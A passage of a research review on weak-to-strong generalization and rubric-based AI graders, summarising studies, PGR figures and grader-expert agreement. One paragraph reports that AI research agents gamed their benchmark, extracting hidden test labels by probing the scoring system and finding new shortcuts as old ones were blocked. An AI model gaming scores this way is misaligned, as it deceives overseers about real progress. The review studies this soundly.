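The effect of other remedies also depended on the task. Having the smallest model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught the next, helped in chess but did little on the language tasks and nothing for reward modelling. Reward models improved by 10 to 20 points of PGR when the student first trained on the text of the replies without any preference labels.

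Training a strong model on weak labels first can also make correct labels more useful. On a subset of the language tasks, a simple linear classifier trained with correct labels on the strong model's internal states was 72% accurate. When the strong model had first been trained on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. This fits a plan in which a weak grader marks most answers and experts mark a few.

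Burns and colleagues concede that their setup may be easier than supervising a superhuman model in two ways. First, a future model trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what people think, so it may imitate a human supervisor's errors more readily than GPT-4 imitates a small model's. Second, the pretraining data may already contain examples of the skill being tested. GPT-4 has probably read many science questions like the ones in the tests, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work for a future model to read.

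They partly checked the second problem with images. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures for a much stronger model that had learned from images without ever seeing a label, and the student still clearly beat its teacher. Jeon and colleagues used the same pairing. Their student scored 66.8% and its teacher 54.9%, against a ceiling of 74.5%, for a PGR of 0.61. So a student can beat its teacher without having seen labels for the task before, at least in object recognition.

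### Methods found by AI agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a more recent study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports a much higher PGR on preference data. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base to pick the better of two chat replies, using labels from the smaller Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Two of them spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which ran experiments in parallel and shared their findings on a forum. After five more days and about $18,000 of computation, the agents reached 0.97.

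One of the agents' best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, gets most of its information from the student:

1. It shows the strong model each pair of replies in both orders and records the model's internal states.
2. It searches those states for a direction that gives confident and consistent answers, so that "A is better" in one order becomes "B is worse" in the other. This technique, contrast-consistent search, uses no labels. It also can't tell which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the teacher's labels.
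3. It compares this direction's verdict on each pair with the teacher's label. Pairs on which the two agree get a high weight, and the rest get a very low one.
4. It trains the strong model once through a sample drawn according to these weights, using the teacher's labels.
5. It makes small random changes to the trained parameters and moves towards the changes that make the model more confident and more consistent across the two orders. This step uses no labels either.
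6. It repeats everything with 16 random seeds and averages the resulting models' predictions, leaving out the extremes.

The score in step 5 is consistency multiplied by confidence. Confidence is measured on a scale where a probability of 0.5 counts as 0 and certainty counts as 1. Suppose a model gives the reply shown first a 0.9 chance of being better, then, after the two replies swap places, gives the one now shown first a 0.1 chance. Its consistency is 1 and its confidence is 0.8, so it scores 0.8. A model that gives 0.9 to whichever reply comes first has the same confidence but a consistency of only 0.2, so it scores 0.16. Preferring whichever reply comes first therefore lowers the score, but a model that always preferred the longer reply would score very well. The method depends on the student's strongest consistent preference being for quality, and the teacher's labels are the main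 safeguard against its being for something else.

The agents also had help that a real supervisor would lack. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a PGR calculated from the correct test labels. Wen and colleagues say this made the test set "essentially" a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. So although the training used only weak labels, the agents selected the method using scores based on correct ones.

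Results on tasks that the agents had not worked on are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study published in April, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging whether mathematical answers were correct. On computer code it reached 0.47, about twice the best human-tuned result. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on what the student could already judge without training, and the student was much worse at judging code. They allowed changes to the methods' settings for the new tasks, but not to the methods themselves.

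The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and stopped using the teacher. On the code task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by which language model had probably written them and learned which groups contained more errors. Some agents extracted the correct labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR went up. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents kept finding new ones as the researchers blocked the old ones.

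The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain on a test of chat helpfulness was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say they used a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiments. That method collects the untrained student's own preferences, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, and combines the two into corrected labels. The preferences collected from Sonnet 4's base model were too weak to correct the labels much. The researchers suspect that their prompting was at fault, because it had the model choose "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

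This single failure shows how much these methods depend on the student. When the student's own judgment is hard to determine, the methods have little to correct the teacher's labels with. The failure is only weak evidence about the 0.93 method, which nobody appears to have tried at that scale.

### Choosing which labels to use

Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead selected reliable labels with a trust function, a small network that uses the teacher's internal state at the end of its answer to predict whether the answer is correct. They trained the network on a benchmark with known answers, applied it to other benchmarks, and kept only the labels it rated highest.

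On multiple-choice questions, a teacher that was right 52.6% of the time produced a filtered set in which 98% of the labels were correct. Training on this set raised a 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1%, about the same as the 87.0% it reached with correct labels. Unfiltered labels raised it to 86.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the filter. The filter mattered much more for the 13-billion-parameter student described earlier, which reached 80.9% with the filter and 74.7% without it.

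The mathematics experiment is closer to rubric training because it used GRPO. The 1.7-billion-parameter teacher solved only about 4% of the problems on AIME, a hard American competition, while the 8-billion-parameter student solved 18.9%. After training on a separate set of problems with the teacher's filtered answers, only about 69% of which were correct, the student solved 26.6% of the AIME problems. With correct answers, it solved 27.4%. With unfiltered answers, it solved 26.0%, which suggests that some of the gain may have come from practice rather than the labels.

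These results fit the theory that random errors slow learning without reversing it. But the teacher produced its labels before the student trained, so the student couldn't exploit the teacher's errors the way a policy can exploit a rubric grader's.

In chess, training on a weak teacher's filtered labels worked better than training on the official solutions. The teacher solved 6.9% of the puzzles, its student solved 44.1%, and a student trained on the official solutions solved 39.9%. The filter tended to keep easier puzzles, and some of the "wrong" moves it kept were stronger than the official ones according to the chess program Stockfish. Replacing those moves with the official solutions lowered the score only slightly, to 43.6%, so the choice of puzzles mattered more than the moves. A chain of progressively larger students, each teaching the next, reached 48.2%.

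A trust function needs some correct labels, and it became less reliable when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. A version for rubrics would presumably need expert-marked answers to learn which of the grader's verdicts to believe.

Another option is to use the weak model's labels only where the strong model needs them. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) train a classifier to recognise questions that the strong model can answer, and use the strong model's own answers as the labels for those. They report that some weak labels are harmful, and that this method beat the alternatives on three benchmarks.

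### Similar models and unfamiliar data

A teacher that makes different mistakes from its student is more useful. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each student on each teacher's labels for 15 language tasks. They measured how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict. If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they will match on 68%. If they instead match on 84%, which is halfway from 68% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The paper's measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

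Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that the more similar the teacher and student were at the start, the less the student gained (correlation −0.85). Much of this reflected the accuracy gap between teacher and student. When they controlled for that gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still statistically significant.

On average, the untrained students scored 75.1%, the teachers 79.2%, students trained on the teachers' labels 82.5%, and students trained on correct labels 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about 0.46. The teachers were weaker in the sense that they were smaller models, but they had trained on correct labels, so they started out better at the tasks than their students. This differs from the case of a rubric grader that has had no such training and grades a policy that is already better at the task.

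The trained students appear to have used what they already knew and also learned some facts from their teachers. On questions that the teacher got wrong and the student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. When the teacher was right and the student trained on correct labels was wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time. Some of the correct answers in this second group could be due to chance, because no two training runs make exactly the same errors.

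Goel, Strüber and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies developed them. This trend is unhelpful if less similar models make better teachers.

A weak teacher does even worse on data unlike what it was trained on. Jeon and colleagues trained teachers on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs degraded in 19 ways, such as blur or noise. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its teacher. The problem was smaller with text. When teachers trained on helpfulness preferences labelled replies for harmlessness, the student's PGR was still 0.22. In a test with medical exams, the teacher learned from Indian questions and labelled American ones. A student with 70 billion parameters scored 27.6%, compared with 25.7% for the teacher and a ceiling of 36.4%.

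*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyzes one kind of data shift mathematically. Photographs of cows usually show grass and photographs of camels usually show sand, so a classifier can learn to use the background. Suppose a small share of the teacher's training photographs are exceptions, such as cows on sand. If the student's photographs contain the same share, the student always outperforms the teacher in the paper's theoretical model, provided the teacher labels enough photographs. If the shares differ, the student's gain over the teacher shrinks as the difference grows, and it can disappear no matter how many photographs the teacher labels. Training a policy against a grader also shifts the data, because the policy's answers change as it learns.

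Jeon and colleagues reduced the damage by using several teachers. The student trains first on examples where all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher. It usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without seeing any correct labels. With three teachers, the PGR rose from 0.22 to 0.59 in the harmlessness experiment, but only from 0.02 to 0.16 on average across three sets of images.

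### Weak models as critics

A weak model might also help by commenting on an answer without judging whether it is right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. The critic can help without knowing the solution, by pointing out that the answer ignores a condition or leaves a step unexplained.

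The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, after criticism from a 3.8-billion-parameter version. It improved less on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 50.5% to 52.0%. In a third experiment, a critic that could solve 40% of 60 competition mathematics problems raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

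It is hard to tell how much of this came from the criticism, because the strong model also got a second attempt. Jin and colleagues compare the revised answers with first attempts, not with revisions made without a critic. Another of their tests suggests that the second attempt matters a lot. They picked critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones, where they could find any, and reused them on other answers to the same question. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one of 16 attempts was right.

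| | IFEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts only | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Revised with the worst critiques | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Revised with each answer's own critique | 90.8% | 90.4% |

On IFEval, revision with bad critiques produced most of the improvement, so asking the model to check its work again might have done nearly as well. On the science questions, bad critiques eliminated the gain, so the content of the critiques clearly mattered.

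Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer without the critic. For each answer, they trained the model's next-word probabilities without the critique to match its probabilities with the critique in view. On IFEval, the average score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On a set of 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

This training relied on correct answers as well as weak supervision. It used only critiques that passed a relevance check and led to a correct revised answer, and confirming that a revision is correct requires knowing the answer. For a treatment plan or a research proposal, someone would have to judge whether each revision was good, which using a weak model was supposed to make unnecessary.

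### What a rubric would change

The weaker models in these experiments judge without written expert criteria. The results show how much bad supervision a stronger model can tolerate, which matters if a rubric grader's scores are poor, but they don't show whether a rubric would have made the scores better.

Most of the tasks also have one correct label, which makes it possible to calculate the PGR. Open-ended answers have no such label, and the closest substitute is an expert's preference. Preference data gave the lowest PGR with plain fine-tuning. The later figure of 0.97 came from agents that could check their progress against correct labels. The students mostly imitate labels instead of maximising a score. Burns and colleagues left open whether a reward model trained on weak labels would stay reliable if another model optimised against it.

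The design could test rubrics directly if a weak grader labelled the same pairs of answers twice, once with an expert rubric and once without. One copy of a strong model could then be trained on each set of labels. Comparing both copies' judgements with those of experts would separate what the rubric contributes from what the strong model already knew.

In such a test, a rubric should make the grader's labels more accurate, and because its knowledge comes from people, it might also make the grader's mistakes less like the student's. But it could also make the remaining mistakes easier to learn. Burns and colleagues found in early experiments that students generalise better when their teacher's errors are hard to imitate. A grader working without criteria may err in scattered ways that a student averages out. If a rubric omits a danger, however, it omits it for every answer to that question,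 so the labels would be more accurate overall but contain a consistent error that is easy to copy.

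## Tests of weak graders on fixed sets of answers

Several groups have run the first half of that experiment. They collect a set of answers, have experts judge them, and then have a model grade the same answers with and without expert information. They don't train a policy, so the experiment takes little compute and is easy to interpret. If the information helps, the model's verdicts move closer to the experts'.

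### Grading with the answer in view

Zhou and colleagues, who argued that graders should get privileged information, tested the idea on three kinds of task. One was answering questions about images, using the 269 questions in Vibe-Eval. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo each answered every question, and about five crowdworkers compared each pair of answers on a seven-point scale. The graders were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model from the same family. Flash was grading at least one model stronger than itself, which is rare in this literature.

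The graders could see up to three extra items: a reference answer by a human expert, a description of the image, and a guideline. In the published prompt, the guideline is one sentence favouring concise answers when they are correct. The table shows how well each grader's ratings correlated with the crowdworkers' average ratings. A value of 1 means the grader and the crowdworkers ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

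| Extra information | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Guideline | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| Image description | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| Reference answer | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| Reference answer and guideline | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| All three | 0.578 | 0.638 |

With the reference answer, Flash did far better than Pro did without it. The kind of information also matters. The guideline alone didn't help Flash, but it added 0.08 once Flash also had the reference answer. The guideline is a rule about correct answers, so it is little use to a grader that can't tell which answers are correct.

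Both graders also matched the crowdworkers' average rating more closely than individual crowdworkers did. This result is less impressive because the crowdworkers could also see the reference answers. Their average rating partly measured how close each answer came to the reference, and the graders with privileged information measured the same thing.

RewardBench, the second test, contains 2,985 prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one people preferred. For this test, the graders received a set of guidelines for each category of prompts. Gemini Pro wrote most of these sets after seeing 20 rated answers per category, and the researchers wrote the set for the trickiest prompts by hand. The guidelines raised Flash's accuracy from 82.1% to 88.0%, about the same as Pro's accuracy without them (88.1%), and raised Pro's to 94.4%. Because the guidelines came from the benchmark's own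 ratings, some of the gain may reflect the benchmark's conventions rather than quality in general.

The third test used 148 Olympiad mathematics problems, of which GPT-4 Turbo had solved about 10%. Human experts judged 136 pairs of solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one solution in every pair, and either Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4o wrote the other, sometimes with hints. The best grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached a correlation of 0.71 with the experts when given a worked solution and about 0.34 without one. Gemini Flash and Gemma 2 27B, a small open-weight model, did better with a worked solution than any model did without one.

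A simple program that compared only the final answers reached 0.60, and just three of the model graders beat it. Much of the worked solution's benefit could therefore come from checking the final answer, which a treatment plan doesn't have. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also grading its own work in every pair, and the earlier bias analysis found that privileged information doesn't reduce a grader's preference for its own answers.

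Zhou and colleagues conclude that weaker models can now rate stronger ones. The Vibe-Eval results support this for Flash grading Pro. The Olympiad results are harder to interpret because it isn't clear which models were weaker. On the original problems without hints, Gemma 2 27B won 41% of its comparisons with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o won 40% of its own comparisons with Claude. Gemma was therefore hardly weaker on these problems than GPT-4o, one of the models it graded. All of these gaps in ability are much smaller than the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which are several generations apart.

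### Questions the grader cannot answer

A grader can be weak on some questions and not on others. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) recorded whether each judge could answer each question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One asks how a two-year lease on telephones affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered every question, and people marked all 1,200 answers right or wrong. Five of the six models then served as judges.

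The study uses Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers using its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had got wrong.

A good reference answer closed most of this gap. The next table covers questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so the researchers could compare human references with human-checked GPT-4o answers.

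| Reference shown to the judge | Kappa where the judge could answer | Kappa where it could not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Written by a person | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.22 | 0.24 |

With a human reference, judges did as well on questions they could not answer (0.57) as they did without one on questions they could answer (0.56). This is probably the clearest support for the idea that written expertise can substitute for a grader's own. In some comparisons, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference judged better than GPT-4o without one, although Qwen had answered only 46% of the finance questions correctly and GPT-4o had answered 68%.

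The checked GPT-4o answers worked nearly as well as human ones, so experts may be able to save time by correcting a model's draft, but they still need to check it. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

In the last row of the table, the judges did worse with a wrong reference than with none on questions that they could answer, so they must often have followed the reference against their own knowledge. A grader that defers to the expert's text will presumably also follow a mistaken criterion in a rubric.

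These questions were designed to have one right answer, and the study dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict. The kappas therefore measure agreement on answers that are easier to grade.

### From reference answers to rubrics

A reference answer contains everything the expert thought worth writing, while a rubric lists some of it as separate items. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks done on a computer, reports that a model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.204 with expert grades without the rubric and 0.627 with it. However, the human graders had used the same rubric, so showing it to the judge was bound to improve the correlation somewhat.

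Gunjal and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately making one answer in each pair worse. They used HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. For 4,203 of the conversations, it also includes an ideal answer approved by clinicians. They had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each ideal answer, choosing a strategy such as adding a subtle or outdated medical claim, removing a warning or a dose, replacing specific advice with generalities, or making the tone dismissive. o3 also had to list all the text it added or removed. People then kept only the versions that were objectively worse in at least one respect, still coherent, and free of dangerous advice, which left 3,027 pairs.

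Judges of different sizes rated each answer from 1 to 10, and a judge was counted as correct on a pair if it rated the original answer higher. Giving the judges a rubric for the question made all of them more accurate. The smallest judges improved the most, which narrowed the gap between them and the largest.

Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the rubric's structure, which breaks a judgement into explicit criteria that a small model can handle. But in this test the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, so it didn't have to assess each item separately. The rubric's content explains the result at least as well, because a large judge can already identify more of what a good answer should contain. Rubrics written with a reference answer also helped more than rubrics written without one, although both kinds have the same structure.

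The test probably makes rubrics look somewhat better than they are. Many of the edits delete facts or warnings from a good answer, which a rubric based on a good answer is likely to list. An added error that no criterion mentions would be harder for a small judge to catch. The ban on dangerous advice also excluded the mistakes that matter most in medicine.

### Whole rubrics and single items

If content matters more than structure, checking items one by one should add little. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tested this along with several other ways of using a rubric. They used five graders (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku) on four sets of answers that experts had already scored:

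- 235 argumentative essays by school pupils
- 48 answers to specialised biology questions, written by the small model Mistral-7B
- logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's interface
- 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests

In the simplest method, the grader saw the whole rubric in one prompt and gave a score. In the second, it judged one rubric item per prompt, and its yes-or-no verdicts were added up. In the third, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail; in the fourth, a model split it into weighted sub-criteria; and in the fifth, a program searched for better wording.

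The simplest method was the most reliable overall, and extra detail sometimes made grading much less accurate. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error was 9.8% of the scoring scale with the original rubric, 23.5% when that rubric was split into sub-criteria, and 43.6% with the rewritten rubric.

Grading one item at a time had mixed results. It seemed most likely to help with the biology rubrics, because they list up to 22 separate things to look for. The table gives each grader's average error on these rubrics, again as a share of the scale.

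| Grader | Whole rubric at once | One item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |

The three smaller models improved and the two larger ones got worse. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once. But with only 48 answers, every difference except Haiku's could easily be due to chance. On the DNA-ordering logs, item-by-item grading raised the error of all five models. So a weak grader may need help with a very long list of criteria, but there is little evidence that grading item by item makes up for a grader's weakness in general.

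In the report, three research assistants with at most introductory college biology also served as weak graders. They marked the biology answers with the same rubrics, and their average error was 18.7%. GPT-4.1's average error was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders. The assistants did not mark any answers without the rubrics, so it isn't known how much the rubrics helped them. Although some of the model graders were weaker than others, all five were surely stronger than the Mistral model whose biology answers they graded.

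### The same rubric in different hands

Graders differ even when they use the same rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had seven models grade the same answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, using the same rubrics. They compared each verdict with the majority vote of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. "False" below means that the grader credited a criterion the panel considered unmet, and "missed" means that the grader did not credit a criterion the panel considered met. All figures are percentages.

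| Grader | Agreement: medical | Agreement: science | False: medical | False: science | Missed: medical | Missed: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
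| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A grader's size is a poor guide to how well it grades. GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 billion parameters, agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical criteria, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion, agreed on 61.9%. This fits the argument in *QUBRIC* that applying a rubric is a skill somewhat separate from general capability. The result could also be partly due to similarity between models from the same company, because the top six graders and one member of the panel all come from OpenAI.

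The columns for false and missed credit show shares of *all* verdicts, since for each grader and subject they add up to 100 with the agreement figure, give or take rounding. The theory of random errors requires conditional rates, meaning how often the grader credits a criterion that is unmet and how often it misses one that is met. Calculating these from the table requires knowing how many criteria the answers met.

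A result in the paper suggests roughly what share of the criteria the answers met. The answers came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any rubric training, and in a separate sample that model met 27.6% of the medical criteria that require something to be present, which carry about 90% of the weight. If the answers met 30% of the criteria, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave false credit on 37.1/70, or 53%, of the unmet criteria and missed credit on 1.0/30, or about 3%, of the met ones. Its *J*, the index that determines whether random errors merely slow learning or reverse it, is then about 1 − 0.53 − 0.03 = 0.44. On the same assumption, GPT-4o-mini's false-credit rate is 15%, its missed-credit rate is 23%, and its *J* is about 0.63. GPT-5's *J* is about 0.84.

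Raw agreement can be badly misleading here. Under the same assumption, a grader that marked every criterion as unmet would reach 70% agreement, more than Qwen3-30B-A3B, but its *J* would be zero. Qwen3-30B-A3B marks far too many criteria as met, but it still distinguishes better answers from worse ones on average.

All seven graders are probably more capable than the model that wrote the answers, so the table shows how much graders can differ even when none is weaker than the model it grades. The results in the lower rows are a reason to worry about using a grader that is weaker.

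### How far experts agree with one another

Agreement with frontier models is only a proxy for agreement with people. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared some of the graders with experts' pass-or-fail labels, about 3,200 each for medicine and science, on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They used macro-F1, which averages separate scores for pass and fail verdicts, so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the three frontier models, which scored between 79.4 and 81.3.

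By this measure the weaker grader trails by 4 to 6 points, compared with 9 and 16 against the panel. The two gaps aren't directly comparable because the answers, the rubrics and the measure all changed. Still, the gap should shrink if the experts' own labels were noisy, and HealthBench shows how noisy such labels can be.

HealthBench's designers had physicians check the verdicts of its automatic grader, GPT-4.1, which achieved a macro-F1 score of 0.709. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzes the data behind this score, which consists of 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between GPT-4.1 and the physicians and among the physicians themselves. Usually two physicians judged whether a given answer met a given criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

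A split rate like that limits how often any grader can match a physician. Suppose there is a shared professional view of each case, and each physician independently departs from it 13% of the time. Two physicians then disagree in 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 23% of cases, which is close to the observed rate. A perfect grader would match any one physician only 87% of the time. A grader that was wrong in 10% of cases would match the physician about 80% of the time, so the measured difference between the two graders would be about 7 points, roughly a quarter less than the real difference of 10.

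Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to the physician and 15.8% to the criterion. The remaining 82% depended on the particular case. The odds that physicians disagreed were more than twice as high when the conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-specified questions would therefore remove some of the disagreement, but missing information explains only about 3% of it.

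Disagreement was rare on answers that were clearly good and common on borderline ones. This is partly arithmetic, since an answer that everybody passes produces no disagreement, but the pattern remained after a check for that. It matters for training with GRPO because sixteen attempts by one policy tend to be similar, and a criterion that all of them plainly meet doesn't affect how they compare. The criteria that separate them are more likely to be the borderline ones, where experts are least sure of the right verdict.

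Experts also write criteria for the setting they know. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, where the emergency number, available drugs and blood pressure guidelines are different. They graded 18 models' answers with both the adapted rubrics and a plain translation. Where the adaptation had changed a criterion, the verdict flipped 17.7% of the time, against 7.3% when the grading was just repeated. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so anyone looking only at overall scores would have missed the problem. A grader that applied the translated criteria perfectly would still have marked down good advice for Japanese patients. Even with criteria reviewed for Japan, two physicians marking the same answers agreed on only 75.6% of them (kappa 0.51).

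### Answers that were not trying to pass

All of these studies used fixed sets of answers from models that had not been trained to satisfy the grader. Gunjal and colleagues' altered answers are an extreme case, because o3 wrote them to be worse while sounding plausible. A model being trained against a grader adapts to it. When Mahmoud and colleagues went on to train a model against GPT-4o-mini, a growing share of the new credit it earned was false.

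A fixed test set can also easily miss an exploitable style. If one ordinary answer in a thousand uses the style, and the grader misjudges every criterion in those answers, the grader's measured agreement with experts falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little for a study of this size to detect. A training run that produces 30,000 answers would include about 30 in that style even if the style never became more common.

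## Training runs rewarded by a rubric grader

A training run can show whether a policy improves despite its grader's mistakes. The grader is usually the stronger model. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 grades HealthBench answers by Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. When the grader is stronger, it is unclear how much of an improvement is due to the rubric.

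A higher score from the grader used in training is weak evidence that a model has improved, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that some of the credit gained during training can be false. Experts' ratings and tests with known answers are better evidence, but many studies rely mainly on rubric scores from another model.

### What expert input added

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others using the physicians' rubrics. GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger than the model being trained, graded the answers in training and in the final test. The runs differed in what the grader was given during training.

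| What the grader saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

The grader gave one overall rating in every run, so the differences between runs come from the information it was given, not from checking items one at a time. Expert information helped, with a reference answer raising the score by 7.8 points and a rubric based on a reference answer raising it by 12.

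No physician contributed to the rubrics in the third row, yet they produced 8.1 of the 12 points, which suggests that most of the gain did not come from expert knowledge. In another comparison, even rubrics by Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model about as capable as the policy, led to a score of 31.9%. A list of criteria may help by getting the grader to apply knowledge it already has. HealthBench may also favour this kind of training, because it gives points for covering a list of items, and a policy that learns to cover many items will do well whoever wrote the list. However, the criteria do seem to need to fit the question, since a fixed list of generic ones, such as being concise and factually correct, did worse in separate runs.

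Using an expert's answer to write the rubric raised the score by about 4 points over a rubric written without one. Having physicians write the criteria added no measurable gain, although physicians also wrote the test's rubrics, which should have given their criteria an advantage. The 1.1-point gap between the last two rows is probably noise, because what appears to be the same recipe as in the fourth row scored 37.2% in another of the paper's comparisons. For the same reason, the third row's 0.3-point lead over the second doesn't support the paper's claim that even its weakest rubric method significantly beat scoring against a reference answer.

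Experts may also not need to say which criteria matter most. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. If these results hold elsewhere, developers could ask experts for good answers and have a model write the criteria.

### Changing the grader

In an appendix, Gunjal and colleagues repeat the training with graders of different sizes, using rubrics that a model wrote for other medical questions. The policy is again Qwen2.5-7B. The smallest grader, Qwen-7B-Instruct, appears to be the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which would make it roughly as strong as the policy.

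| Grader | Score after training without rubrics | Score after training with rubrics | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

With rubrics, the 7B grader trained a better policy than any of the larger graders did without them. We would expect this if written criteria can replace a grader's own knowledge. But the rubrics helped the 14B grader by only 0.1 points, and the 7B grader also did better than the 14B and 32B graders when all three had rubrics. There is no obvious reason why a smaller model from the same family would grade better, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The average gain from rubrics across the four graders is about 2 points.

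Other experiments confirm that graders with identical rubrics train quite different policies. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five graders, all presumably stronger than it. The untrained model scored 0.257 on the English part of HealthBench, and the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the trained models' accuracy ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%.

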